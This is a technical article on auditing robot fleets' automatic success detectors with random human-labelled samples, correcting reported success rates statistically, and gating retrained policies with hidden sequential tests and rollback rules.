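A fleet operator can correct the reported success rate to within about four percentage points by having people label a few hundred episodes drawn at random. The operator still won't know which of the other labels are wrong, and the sample will contain few rare errors unless the operator also picks episodes likely to have them.

The sample has to come from the fleet's own episodes. In *RoboFQE* (2026), a learned auto-labeler was 97.4 percent accurate in simulation after fine-tuning, but 83.3 percent accurate on 250 real episodes without fine-tuning.

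### Running the audit

1. Write down what counts as a success and which episodes the result should describe, such as all of this week's cup placements. Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboGrade*, found that evaluators in one robot comparison could count lifting an object as a success even if the robot then dropped it.
2. Have software draw episodes at random from the complete list, and record each episode's chance of selection. No formula can correct a hand-picked sample, because those chances are unknown.
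3. Hide the automatic label, and show reviewers every camera view and the scene before the attempt. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, give the example of a robot that had to lower the heat under a kettle. It turned the knob up, but the knob was still in the low range, so the final image looked like a success.
4. Have two people label part of the sample separately and a third person settle their disagreements. Record how often the first two disagreed.
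5. Estimate the success rate and the detector's error rates, correct the fleet's figure, and report the margin of error.

Reviewers won't be able to judge every episode. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from robot recordings and left out episodes whose outcome was still ambiguous after people had checked them. Leaving such episodes out of an audit would probably make the fleet's detector look better than it is, because it has to label them too. The operator can instead calculate the success rate twice, counting the unclear episodes first as successes and then as failures.

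If reviewers also record the type of each failure, the operator can reuse their labels to check a detector before training.

### Two ways to correct the success rate

Suppose a fleet sets aside 400 random episodes for people to label. Its detector labels 82 percent of the other 10,000 as successes. The audit gives these counts:

| | Detector: success | Detector: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
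| Real success | 280 | 12 | 292 |
| Real failure | 48 | 60 | 108 |
| Total | 328 | 72 | 400 |

The detector accepts *a* = 48/108 = 44.4 percent of failures and rejects *b* = 12/292 = 4.1 percent of successes. Its balanced accuracy is 0.76, about the same as the best average in FailBench.

The Rogan–Gladen estimate, which dates from 1978 and comes from disease screening, applies the loss correction described earlier to the fleet's average label. If the detector accepts a share *q* of episodes, the true success rate is

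*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*) = (0.82 − 0.444) / 0.514 = 0.73.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a correction that doesn't need separate error rates. It takes the average automatic label over the 10,000 episodes and adds the average difference between the human and automatic labels in the audit. The human label is higher in 12 audited episodes and lower in 48, so

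*p* = 0.82 + (12 − 48)/400 = 0.82 − 0.09 = 0.73.

Survey statisticians know this formula as the difference estimator. Its 95 percent interval is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*σ*²(difference)/400 + *σ*²(automatic)/10,000).

The differences have a variance of 0.15 − 0.09² = 0.142, and the automatic labels have a variance of 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. The margin is therefore 3.8 points, and the interval runs from about 69 to 77 percent.

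A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the automatic labels by a factor *λ*, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible:

*p* = (average human label) + *λ* × (average automatic label in the fleet − average automatic label in the audit).

Here the best *λ* is about 0.66. The last column of the table shows how many human labels alone would give the same margin.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) | Equivalent human labels |
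|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels, uncorrected | 82% | 0.8 | none (the estimate is biased) |
| 400 human labels alone | 73% | 4.4 | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 73% | 6.1 | about 210 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73% | 3.8 | about 530 |
| PPI++ | 73% | 3.5 | about 610 |

The uncorrected figure has the smallest margin of error but is the only wrong estimate. Rogan–Gladen is less precise than ignoring the detector, because dividing by 0.514 nearly doubles every chance difference between the audit and the fleet. The other estimates in the table agree exactly only because the detector accepted 82 percent of episodes in both the audit and the fleet. If it had accepted 80 percent of the 10,000 fleet episodes, prediction-powered inference would give 71 percent and Rogan–Gladen 69 percent.

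*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect labeler that does better than guessing. The paper also tests the methods on people's preferences between chatbots, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which ruled out almost nothing, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

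These margins assume a random sample of individual episodes. If reviewers instead label whole shifts from a few robots, the true margin is larger because episodes within a shift resemble one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem in reviews of scientific papers by resampling whole papers, with all their reviews, 10,000 times and recalculating the estimate each time. A fleet operator could resample whole shifts in the same way.

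### Why each policy needs its own audit

The practical attraction of Rogan–Gladen is that an operator who already knows the detector's error rates could apply them to a new policy without new human labels. This works only if the error rates stay the same, and the results in *PROVE* show that it can fail badly.

Lyu and colleagues compared a kitchen simulator's built-in success checks with human labels on 6,500 episodes from one policy. The checks accepted 22.3 percent of failures and rejected 37.2 percent of successes. At those rates, even a policy that never failed would pass only 62.8 percent of the time, but three of the four other policies in the paper passed 66 to 87 percent of the time from the same starting positions. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the first policy's error rates would give those three policies success rates above 100 percent, as high as 159 percent, so the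 error rates must have differed considerably between policies.

The formula can also give a negative rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes for disease screening. An operator can tell that an impossible rate is wrong, but may not notice an error when the result is plausible. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used shared error rates to compare two language models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the corrected estimates showed it as 22 or 33 points less accurate, depending on the judge, and both intervals excluded zero.

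Fiedler recommends measuring 1 − *a* − *b* separately for each model, with an interval, before sharing error rates between them. For a fleet, this means auditing new episodes after each retraining round. That audit gives the operator human labels for the current policy, so the operator can use prediction-powered inference instead of sharing error rates.

### When automatic labels help more

With human labels alone, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). With prediction-powered inference, it is close to the detector's error rate if the fleet is much larger than the audit and false positives and false negatives roughly cancel. Automatic labels therefore narrow the interval only if the error rate is below about *p*(1 − *p*). This limit is 20 percent for a policy that succeeds 73 percent of the time, but less than 5 percent for one that succeeds 95 percent of the time. If the policy improves and the detector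 doesn't, the automatic labels can widen the interval, though PPI++ largely avoids this by reducing *λ*.

In the example, the detector is wrong 15 percent of the time, so its labels add little. If it were wrong only 5 percent of the time, with 3 percent accepted failures and 2 percent rejected successes, the margin of error would be 2.3 points, and the 400 human labels would give an estimate as precise as about 1,400 human labels alone. Collecting more automatic labels would help much less, since even an unlimited number would reduce the original margin only from 3.8 to 3.7 points.

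Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found the same pattern using simulated trials instead of automatic labels. People scored a real robot's attempts to pick up 60 different objects from five starting positions each. The team repeated those attempts in simulation and added as many as 700 simulated objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding the simulated trials narrowed the 90 percent interval from 18.7 to 16.0 points. The team estimates that this saved over 25 percent of the real trials otherwise needed to reach that width.

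With a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20 percent. When the team left out the hardest starting position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and simulation no longer helped. The remaining attempts mostly succeeded, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences between them. A fleet's success detector may have the same problem when the policy is very reliable.

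In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) also use results from older policies. They train a model to predict a policy's score from the starting situation and easily collected measurements, then correct its predictions with results from the current policy. In one test they had 200 results for a new driving policy and 1,000 for each of five earlier versions. The method reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4 percent, making it as precise as an estimate from about 325 results for the new policy alone. These were simulated drives standing in for road tests, but the method also reduced the variance for a real robot arm stacking blocks.

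The older results can train the predictor, but the episodes used in the final estimate must come from the conditions in which the policy will work. A fleet could likewise use human labels from earlier rounds to improve its detector, as long as the correction uses labels from the current round. The detector must not have trained on the labels that correct it, or its errors will look smaller than they are. Cross-fitting, which *SimPT* uses for value functions, allows each label to be used for both training and correction.

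### Rare errors and suspicious groups

If an error affects a share *r* of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random episodes is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Reviewers need 299 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing an error that affects 1 percent of episodes, and 2,995 for one that affects 0.1 percent. If they find no cases in 400 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 percent.

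If a detector never flags an error, its own count doesn't help estimate how often that error occurs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about an automated judge of customer-service conversations. When the judge reports no failures, no correction formula can put a bound on the true failure rate without separate human labels.

Oversampling gets more information from the same number of human labels. If the operator suspects that the detector makes more mistakes when the arm hides the object at the end of the video, software can divide the 10,000 episodes into three groups and sample heavily from the group where the object is hidden.

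| Group | Episodes | Audited | Wrong labels found | Each audited episode represents | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, object visible | 7,700 | 200 | 24 | 38.5 | 924 |
| Accepted, object hidden | 500 | 100 | 55 | 5 | 275 |
| Rejected | 1,800 | 100 | 17 | 18 | 306 |

Each audited episode counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. With *π* for that chance, the corrected success rate is

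(1/10,000) × [number of accepted episodes + sum of (human label − automatic label)/*π* over the audited episodes].

This gives (8,200 − 924 − 275 + 306)/10,000 = 73.1 percent, with a margin of 3.7 points. Without the weights, the operator would count 238 successes among the 400 audited episodes and report 59.5 percent.

The margin of error is about the same as for the simple random audit, but reviewers get 100 episodes with a hidden object instead of the 20 a random sample would contain. The labels are wrong in 55 of those 100 episodes, and reviewers can study them to find out why.

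Every group of episodes needs some chance of selection, including those that look safe. Reviewing only rejected or low-confidence episodes misses failures that the detector accepts with confidence, and it can make the reported success rate less accurate. If people reviewed all 1,800 rejected episodes in the example, they would find about 300 successes, and the operator would raise the reported success rate from 82 to 85 percent, even though the true rate is 73 percent.

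*RoboGrade* shows how much a review of suspicious cases can miss. GPT-6.1 Sol labeled about 2,300 robot episodes for success, progress, harm and retries. Software flagged 756 for human review because the model was unsure, its label conflicted with the original one, or its answers contradicted one another. Navasardyan and colleagues also had people check 400 randomly chosen unflagged episodes, and 10 percent needed at least one label changed. At that rate, around 150 of the roughly 1,550 unflagged episodes had at least one wrong label. The true number may be higher, because reviewers could see the model's labels and may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen.

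Reviewing only the episodes on which two detectors disagree misses the errors they share. Lyu and colleagues had people review all 8,677 episodes on which PROVE and the simulator's checks disagreed, without showing them either judgment. The reviewers agreed with PROVE 95 percent of the time, which is good evidence that PROVE is the better of the two, but they didn't see the 17,323 episodes on which both gave the same answer.

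### When people disagree

Human labels also contain errors, which the formulas don't account for. In *PROVE*, a second person relabeled 1,000 random episodes and agreed with the first on 95.4 percent. In *RoboLineage* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97 percent of outcomes but only 91 percent of the phases in which failures began.

Near misses and long recordings are harder for people to label. Two raters in *PACER* (2026), a study of robots taking computers apart, agreed on all 100 cases when judging success and on 93 of 100 when judging near misses. In *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators looked for failures in robot videos made by video-generation models. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63 for clips longer than 80 seconds.

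If two people make independent mistakes at the same rate, 95.4 percent agreement means each is wrong about 2.4 percent of the time. The true error rate can be higher, because two people may misread the same video in the same way.

Small human error rates matter most when the policy rarely fails. Suppose 970 of 1,000 episodes are real successes, and reviewers mislabel 3 percent of successes and 3 percent of failures. They will label about 58 episodes as failures, and half of those will really be successes. A detector that accepts 10 percent of real failures and 95 percent of real successes will then appear to accept just over half of all failures. An operator might replace a good detector because of the reviewers' mistakes.

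A second review of the episodes labeled as failures would remove many of these errors. If the second reviewer rechecks only the episodes on which the person and the detector disagree, every correction moves the human labels toward the detector's and makes the detector look more accurate. The second reviewer should also get a random sample of episodes on which the two agreed, mixed in with the rest, and shouldn't be told which are which.

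### From a corrected average to better training data

Correcting the fleet's success rate from 82 to 73 percent leaves the training labels unchanged. About 1,200 of the 8,200 accepted episodes are failures, but reviewers have identified only the few in their sample. Filtered imitation learning would still train on the rest.

The operator can use each group's error rate to decide which groups to act on. The table continues the hidden-object example and lists what the operator could do with that group before filtered imitation.

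| Action on accepted episodes with a hidden object | Extra human labels | Failures in the training data | Good episodes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.6% | 0 |
| Give the group half weight | 0 | 13.4% | 0, but 225 count half |
| Drop the group | 0 | 12.0% | 225 |
| Have people label the whole group | 400 | 11.7% | 0 |

None of the actions changes the overall percentage much, because most of the accepted failures are in the larger group. But if the 275 hidden failures all show the same mistake, such as a cup left on the edge of a shelf, removing them could help the policy more than you would expect from the percentages. Giving the smaller group half weight is the weakest option, since more than half of its episodes would still be bad examples. Dropping the group also removes good examples of movements that block the camera.

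Labeling the whole group is probably worth the effort, because every 100 labels would remove about 55 failures, compared with 12 in the group where the object stays visible. The operator can use the same comparison to decide which group to label next.

If a detector accepts failures and successes on one task at nearly the same rate, reweighting within that task can't help. The operator then has to have people label the task's data, add a sensor, or leave the task out of the training round. Leaving data out can remove a large share of the dataset. *RoboFAC* (2025) removed 3,809 of 12,368 recorded robot attempts (31 percent) after people had rated their quality.

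*RoboLineage* had experts decide how each of 500 episodes should be used, then counted how many of the 194 they rejected an automated system would still let into training. A fleet operator can calculate the same figure from an audit by having reviewers decide whether each episode is a good example to copy. Their answer can differ from the outcome label, because an episode may complete its task and still be a poor example.

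## Deciding whether to deploy the retrained policy

Correcting the labels doesn't guarantee a better policy, so a fleet operator still has to compare the retrained policy with the one it would replace. The success detector that chose the training episodes could do this with almost no extra work, but it would overrate the new policy if training had made the failures it mistakes for successes more common. In the example with two ways of placing a cup, the labeled success rate rose even though the true rate fell.

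### Two causes of a false gain

Huang and colleagues, who compared refreshed and frozen classifiers in their SealedLoop system, distinguish two reasons why a reported gain may be false. Judge error means that the judge mismeasures the policies on the loop's own test data. A transfer gap means that the gain on that data is real but doesn't carry over to new conditions. Together they make up the whole difference:

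reported gain − gain in new conditions = judge error + transfer gap.

Suppose a fleet trains and tests its policies in one store, and the detector reports that the new policy succeeds 12 percentage points more often than the old one. People who watch the same test episodes find a gain of 7 points, so the judge error is 5 points. In a second store, the new policy does 2 points worse than the old one, so the transfer gap is 9 points. A perfect detector would still have reported a 7-point gain in the first store, so finding the transfer gap requires trials in new conditions.

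### How SealedLoop decides

SealedLoop, published in November 2026, adds an evaluator that the training process can't see. Each round has four steps.

1. Before training, the software fixes the test conditions and the scoring method, and hides both from the training process.
2. The training process produces a candidate policy using only the loop's own judge.
3. The old policy and the candidate attempt the task from the same starting conditions. After each pair of attempts, the software updates a statistical test. It stops when the test shows that the candidate is better or worse, or when it reaches a set number of pairs.
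4. The software keeps the candidate only if the test showed that it is better. The training process receives the decision but no scores.

If the training process had access to the test conditions, it could fit the retrained policy to them, and the test would then show a gain that does not occur under other conditions.

### A test that allows repeated looks

Robot trials are slow, so an operator will want to stop as soon as the result is clear. Stopping this way makes ordinary significance tests unreliable, because each extra check of the results is another chance to mistake a lucky streak for an improvement. Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, simulated comparisons between equally good policies, checking the results after every 100 episodes up to 1,200. A standard paired test with a nominal 5 percent error rate declared a false improvement in 16.1 percent of the comparisons.

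A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation. With a 95 percent confidence sequence, there is a 95 percent chance that every interval in the series contains the true average, so the operator can stop at any point. SealedLoop uses a version from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020).

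The method works like a bet. Suppose you start with $1 and stake half of your money on the candidate in every pair. Your money grows by half if only the candidate succeeds, shrinks by half if only the old policy succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. When the policies are equally good, the bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often you check.

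Eight wins without a loss turn $1 into $25.63, which is enough to accept the candidate. If the first decisive pair is a loss, the candidate then needs ten wins, because nine bring the total only to $19.22.

SealedLoop places bets like this against every possible size of gain, in both directions, and adjusts the stakes using earlier pairs. The current interval consists of the gains against which the money has never reached $20. Starting with the tenth pair, the software accepts the candidate if the whole interval is above zero and rejects it if the whole interval is below zero. The chance of accepting a candidate that is no better is at most 5 percent per round, so 20 rounds could include one such mistake on average. In simulations of SealedLoop's manipulation tests, the rate of these mistakes was at most 1.2 percent.

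The 5 percent limit assumes that the pairs are independent. In SealedLoop's recordings, six attempts from the same starting position all had the same outcome 93 percent of the time. An operator should therefore use many starting positions instead of repeating a few.

Several other sequential tests exist for robots. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one for success-or-failure results, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) covers graded scores, and *AnyRank* (2026) ranks more than two policies.

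### Results with a simulated robot arm

Nine runs of the grocery-basket experiments used the classifier to choose which candidates to keep, and another nine used the hidden evaluator, which relied on the simulator's own record of success. In the first five rounds of each run, 90 rounds in total, the classifier showed a gain in 5 rounds where the hidden evaluator showed a loss. Judge error caused these disagreements, since both evaluations drew their starting conditions from the same distribution. In one round, the classifier also wrongly accepted 65 of 196 failures.

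A third set of nine runs let true outcomes decide, using only the 300 pairs per round that the classifier had.

| What decided | Candidates kept | Worse candidates kept | Confirmed gains discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden evaluator, up to 1,000 pairs | 12 of 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier, 300 pairs | 13 of 45 | 1 | 3 |
| True outcomes, 300 pairs | 13 of 45 | 0 | 1 |

The hidden evaluator sets the standard in this table, so its own zeros are true by definition.

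The classifier's mistakes did surprisingly little damage to the final policies. On the usual starting positions, success rose by an average of 21 points in the classifier's runs and 18 points in the hidden evaluator's runs. On new starting positions, it rose by 2 points with the classifier and 6 with the hidden evaluator. With nine runs each, these differences are too small to show that either judge produced better policies. However, one of the classifier's runs ended 13 points below its starting policy on the new positions.

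The classifier did so well partly because it rarely approved a candidate without strong evidence. Its decision differed from the hidden evaluator's in 26 of 114 rounds, including some longer runs, and in 25 of those 26 its test was still undecided after 300 pairs. The number of pairs mattered about as much as the judge. In the classifier's runs, substituting true outcomes on the same pairs changed 6 of 45 decisions, and raising the number of pairs changed 8.

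### Results in driving

In the driving experiments, the policies trained on recordings from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the hidden evaluator scored them on recordings from Boston. The loop's learned critic reported a gain in 10 of 45 rounds where the Boston score fell.

A transfer gap appeared in every round. In control runs that started from a stronger policy, candidates gained 0.047 to 0.058 on the loop's own test images, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lost 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. A test with perfectly accurate scores on the loop's own images would have kept 8 of these 15 candidates. About 70 percent of the drop already appeared on new recordings from the three training cities. For a robot fleet, testing on new days and with new objects at the same site might therefore expose much of the gap.

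To check that the hidden test wasn't rejecting everything, Huang and colleagues ran it on 76 pairs of driving policies whose true difference they had measured on all the Boston recordings. It accepted 11 of 12 real gains, none of 59 losses and none of 5 differences near zero.

An ordinary test on 50 recorded drives, with that number fixed beforehand, found an average of 10.8 of the 12 gains using 22 percent of the images, while the sequential test found 11.2 using 53 percent. An operator who will keep to a planned number of trials can use an ordinary test.

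The hidden test can also be too strict. In another driving loop, where training usually helped, it accepted all 11 first improvements but left 21 smaller later changes undecided. With this test, the score rose from 0.638 to 0.674. The learned critic reached only 0.649, but an ordinary test using true scores on the loop's own images reached 0.689. The gains in this loop carried over to Boston, so accepting more of them led to a higher final score.

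Huang and colleagues tested one published training step on a full-size electric van, using a 144-meter route with a curve. The step had raised the policy's simulator score from 0.861 to 0.904. The safety driver didn't know which version was driving. The newer version went farther in all six pairs of runs, averaging 51.6 meters before the driver intervened, compared with 41.2 meters for the older one. A simple sign test favors the newer version (*p* = 0.016), but the sequential test was inconclusive after so few pairs. Neither version completed the route, so an operator needs a minimum performance standard as well as a comparison between versions.

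### Choosing a winner by luck

Even with an accurate judge, testing many policies and keeping the highest score can overstate a gain. Yu's automated training loop ran 27 rounds in simulation to improve a robot policy, testing each candidate on 100 episodes. The best score was 63 percent. When the loop tested that policy repeatedly, the policy succeeded in 56.5 percent of 1,200 episodes.

The score of a policy that succeeds 56.5 percent of the time will vary by about 5 points between 100-episode tests. If 27 equally good policies are each tested this way, the highest score will be almost 10 points too high on average. In a separate training run, two versions had recorded scores of 48 and 53 percent, but both scored 46 percent over 200 new episodes.

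Retesting the winner on new episodes and reporting only that result corrects the inflated score. Requiring a larger lead before replacing the current policy also reduces false improvements, but it can leave a worse policy in place. Yu compared ways of choosing among eight versions from one training run. The last version succeeded 60 percent of the time on held-out tasks. Methods that chose by measured score averaged 50 to 54.4 percent, and the one that required the largest lead did worst. The versions that did best on the selection tasks were not the ones that did best on the held-out tasks. Because the last version happened to be the best in this single training run, the result doesn't show that fleets should always deploy the latest policy.

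### Accepting every update

In *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, Wang and colleagues ran the same training with and without a check on each new policy. On the pick-and-place tasks described earlier, the check prevented most of the drop in success. On a second set of tasks, the final policies succeeded at 43.7 percent of 1,000 new object placements without the check and 59.2 percent with it. The check helped in every run of both comparisons. In one additional run without it, success fell to 1.2 percent, while the matching run with it ended at 55.1 percent.

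Accepting a bad update does lasting damage because the worse policy collects the next round's data. The check mainly blocked large drops. Chance alone made the measured difference between a policy and its successor vary by about 3.4 points. The check can't make a bad training method work, and here it only preserved most of the starting performance. In other runs with a better training method, a looser check that tolerated drops of up to 5 points gave final results similar to those of the stricter check.

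Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, tested each candidate policy during normal work, with the old policy available as a fallback. Their check rejected 5 of 12 candidates. Over ten simulated tasks, their system reached 73.8 percent success, compared with 65.8 percent for a system that retrained on a schedule and deployed every update. Their system also chose when to train, so the check may explain only part of the difference.

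### A decision procedure

An operator should settle the following before seeing any test results.

1. **Metrics.** The main metric should be success without human help, with a minimum acceptable rate. People should judge the attempts without knowing which policy produced them. When Huang and colleagues tried a VLM in place of the simulator's record, it accepted 24 percent of failures and rejected 18 percent of successes.
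2. **Failure types.** The operator should list the failures that matter, such as wrong objects, edge placements and damage, and set the largest acceptable increase for each. A test of success alone would have approved the policy that learned to open the wrong drawer. Zhang and colleagues also check that a candidate still performs the skills that earlier updates improved.
3. **Conditions.** Both policies should start from the same positions, in random order. Some positions, objects and sites should be absent from training, and each round should use new ones.
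4. **Number of trials.** If *g* is the smallest gain worth detecting and *d* is the share of pairs in which only one policy succeeds, an ordinary paired test needs about 7.85(*d* − *g*²)/*g*² pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain.

| Gain to detect | Pairs in which only one policy succeeds | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 150 |
| 5 points | 15% | 460 |
| 2 points | 10% | 1,950 |

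The 96-robot phone-packing fleet could run 460 pairs of attempts in about 25 minutes, but people would still have to judge all 920. A sequential test can stop sooner if the gain is large, but it may need more pairs if the gain is small. Rare failures such as damage need a separate calculation, like the one for rare labeling errors in an audit.

#### When to roll back

Testing before deployment should take priority over monitoring, which can catch a bad policy only after it is in use. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged 12 updates to a simulated two-armed robot. A test before deployment rejected all 12, as expected given how severe the damage was, but it also rejected 22.5 percent of undamaged updates, some of which may have been worse than the old policy. A monitor that restored the old policy when reward fell by more than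 15 percent caught only 9 of the 12, and all three misses occurred in one run.

The operator should deploy an approved policy on a few robots first, label a random sample of their episodes, and roll back if success falls below the agreed minimum or a failure type exceeds its limit. The operator should compare the results with the old policy's recorded performance, because a moving average of recent results would fall along with a slow decline and might never trigger a rollback.

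The old policy may not work with newer software, so the operator needs to save the whole set of compatible components, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends. Restoring them won't fix boxes that the robots have already packed badly.

#### When the test is undecided

The default should be to keep the old policy. A few more trials probably won't settle the question, since Huang and colleagues estimated that their undecided tests with the hidden evaluator would typically have needed another 4.7 times the planned number of pairs.

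With a sequential test, the operator can keep adding pairs without raising the error rate. Restarting the test with the same candidate does raise it, because each new test gives the candidate another chance to pass by luck. If more trials cost too much, the operator can train the candidate further and then compare it with the policy still in use. Several gains that are too small to detect separately may add up to one that is large enough to detect.

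*RoboLineage* records four possible decisions: deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data. Its software recommends one, but a person has to approve any deployment or rollback. For a fleet, the test results could lead to those decisions as follows.

| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Better, above the minimum, and within every failure limit | Deploy on a few robots, then on the rest |
| Better overall, but one failure type exceeds its limit | Hold, and check whether the detector accepts that failure |
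| Better in familiar conditions but worse in new ones | Hold, and collect data in the new conditions |
| Undecided | Hold, and either continue the test or train further |
| Worse | Keep the old policy, and look for the cause before retraining |
| Falls below the minimum after deployment | Roll back |
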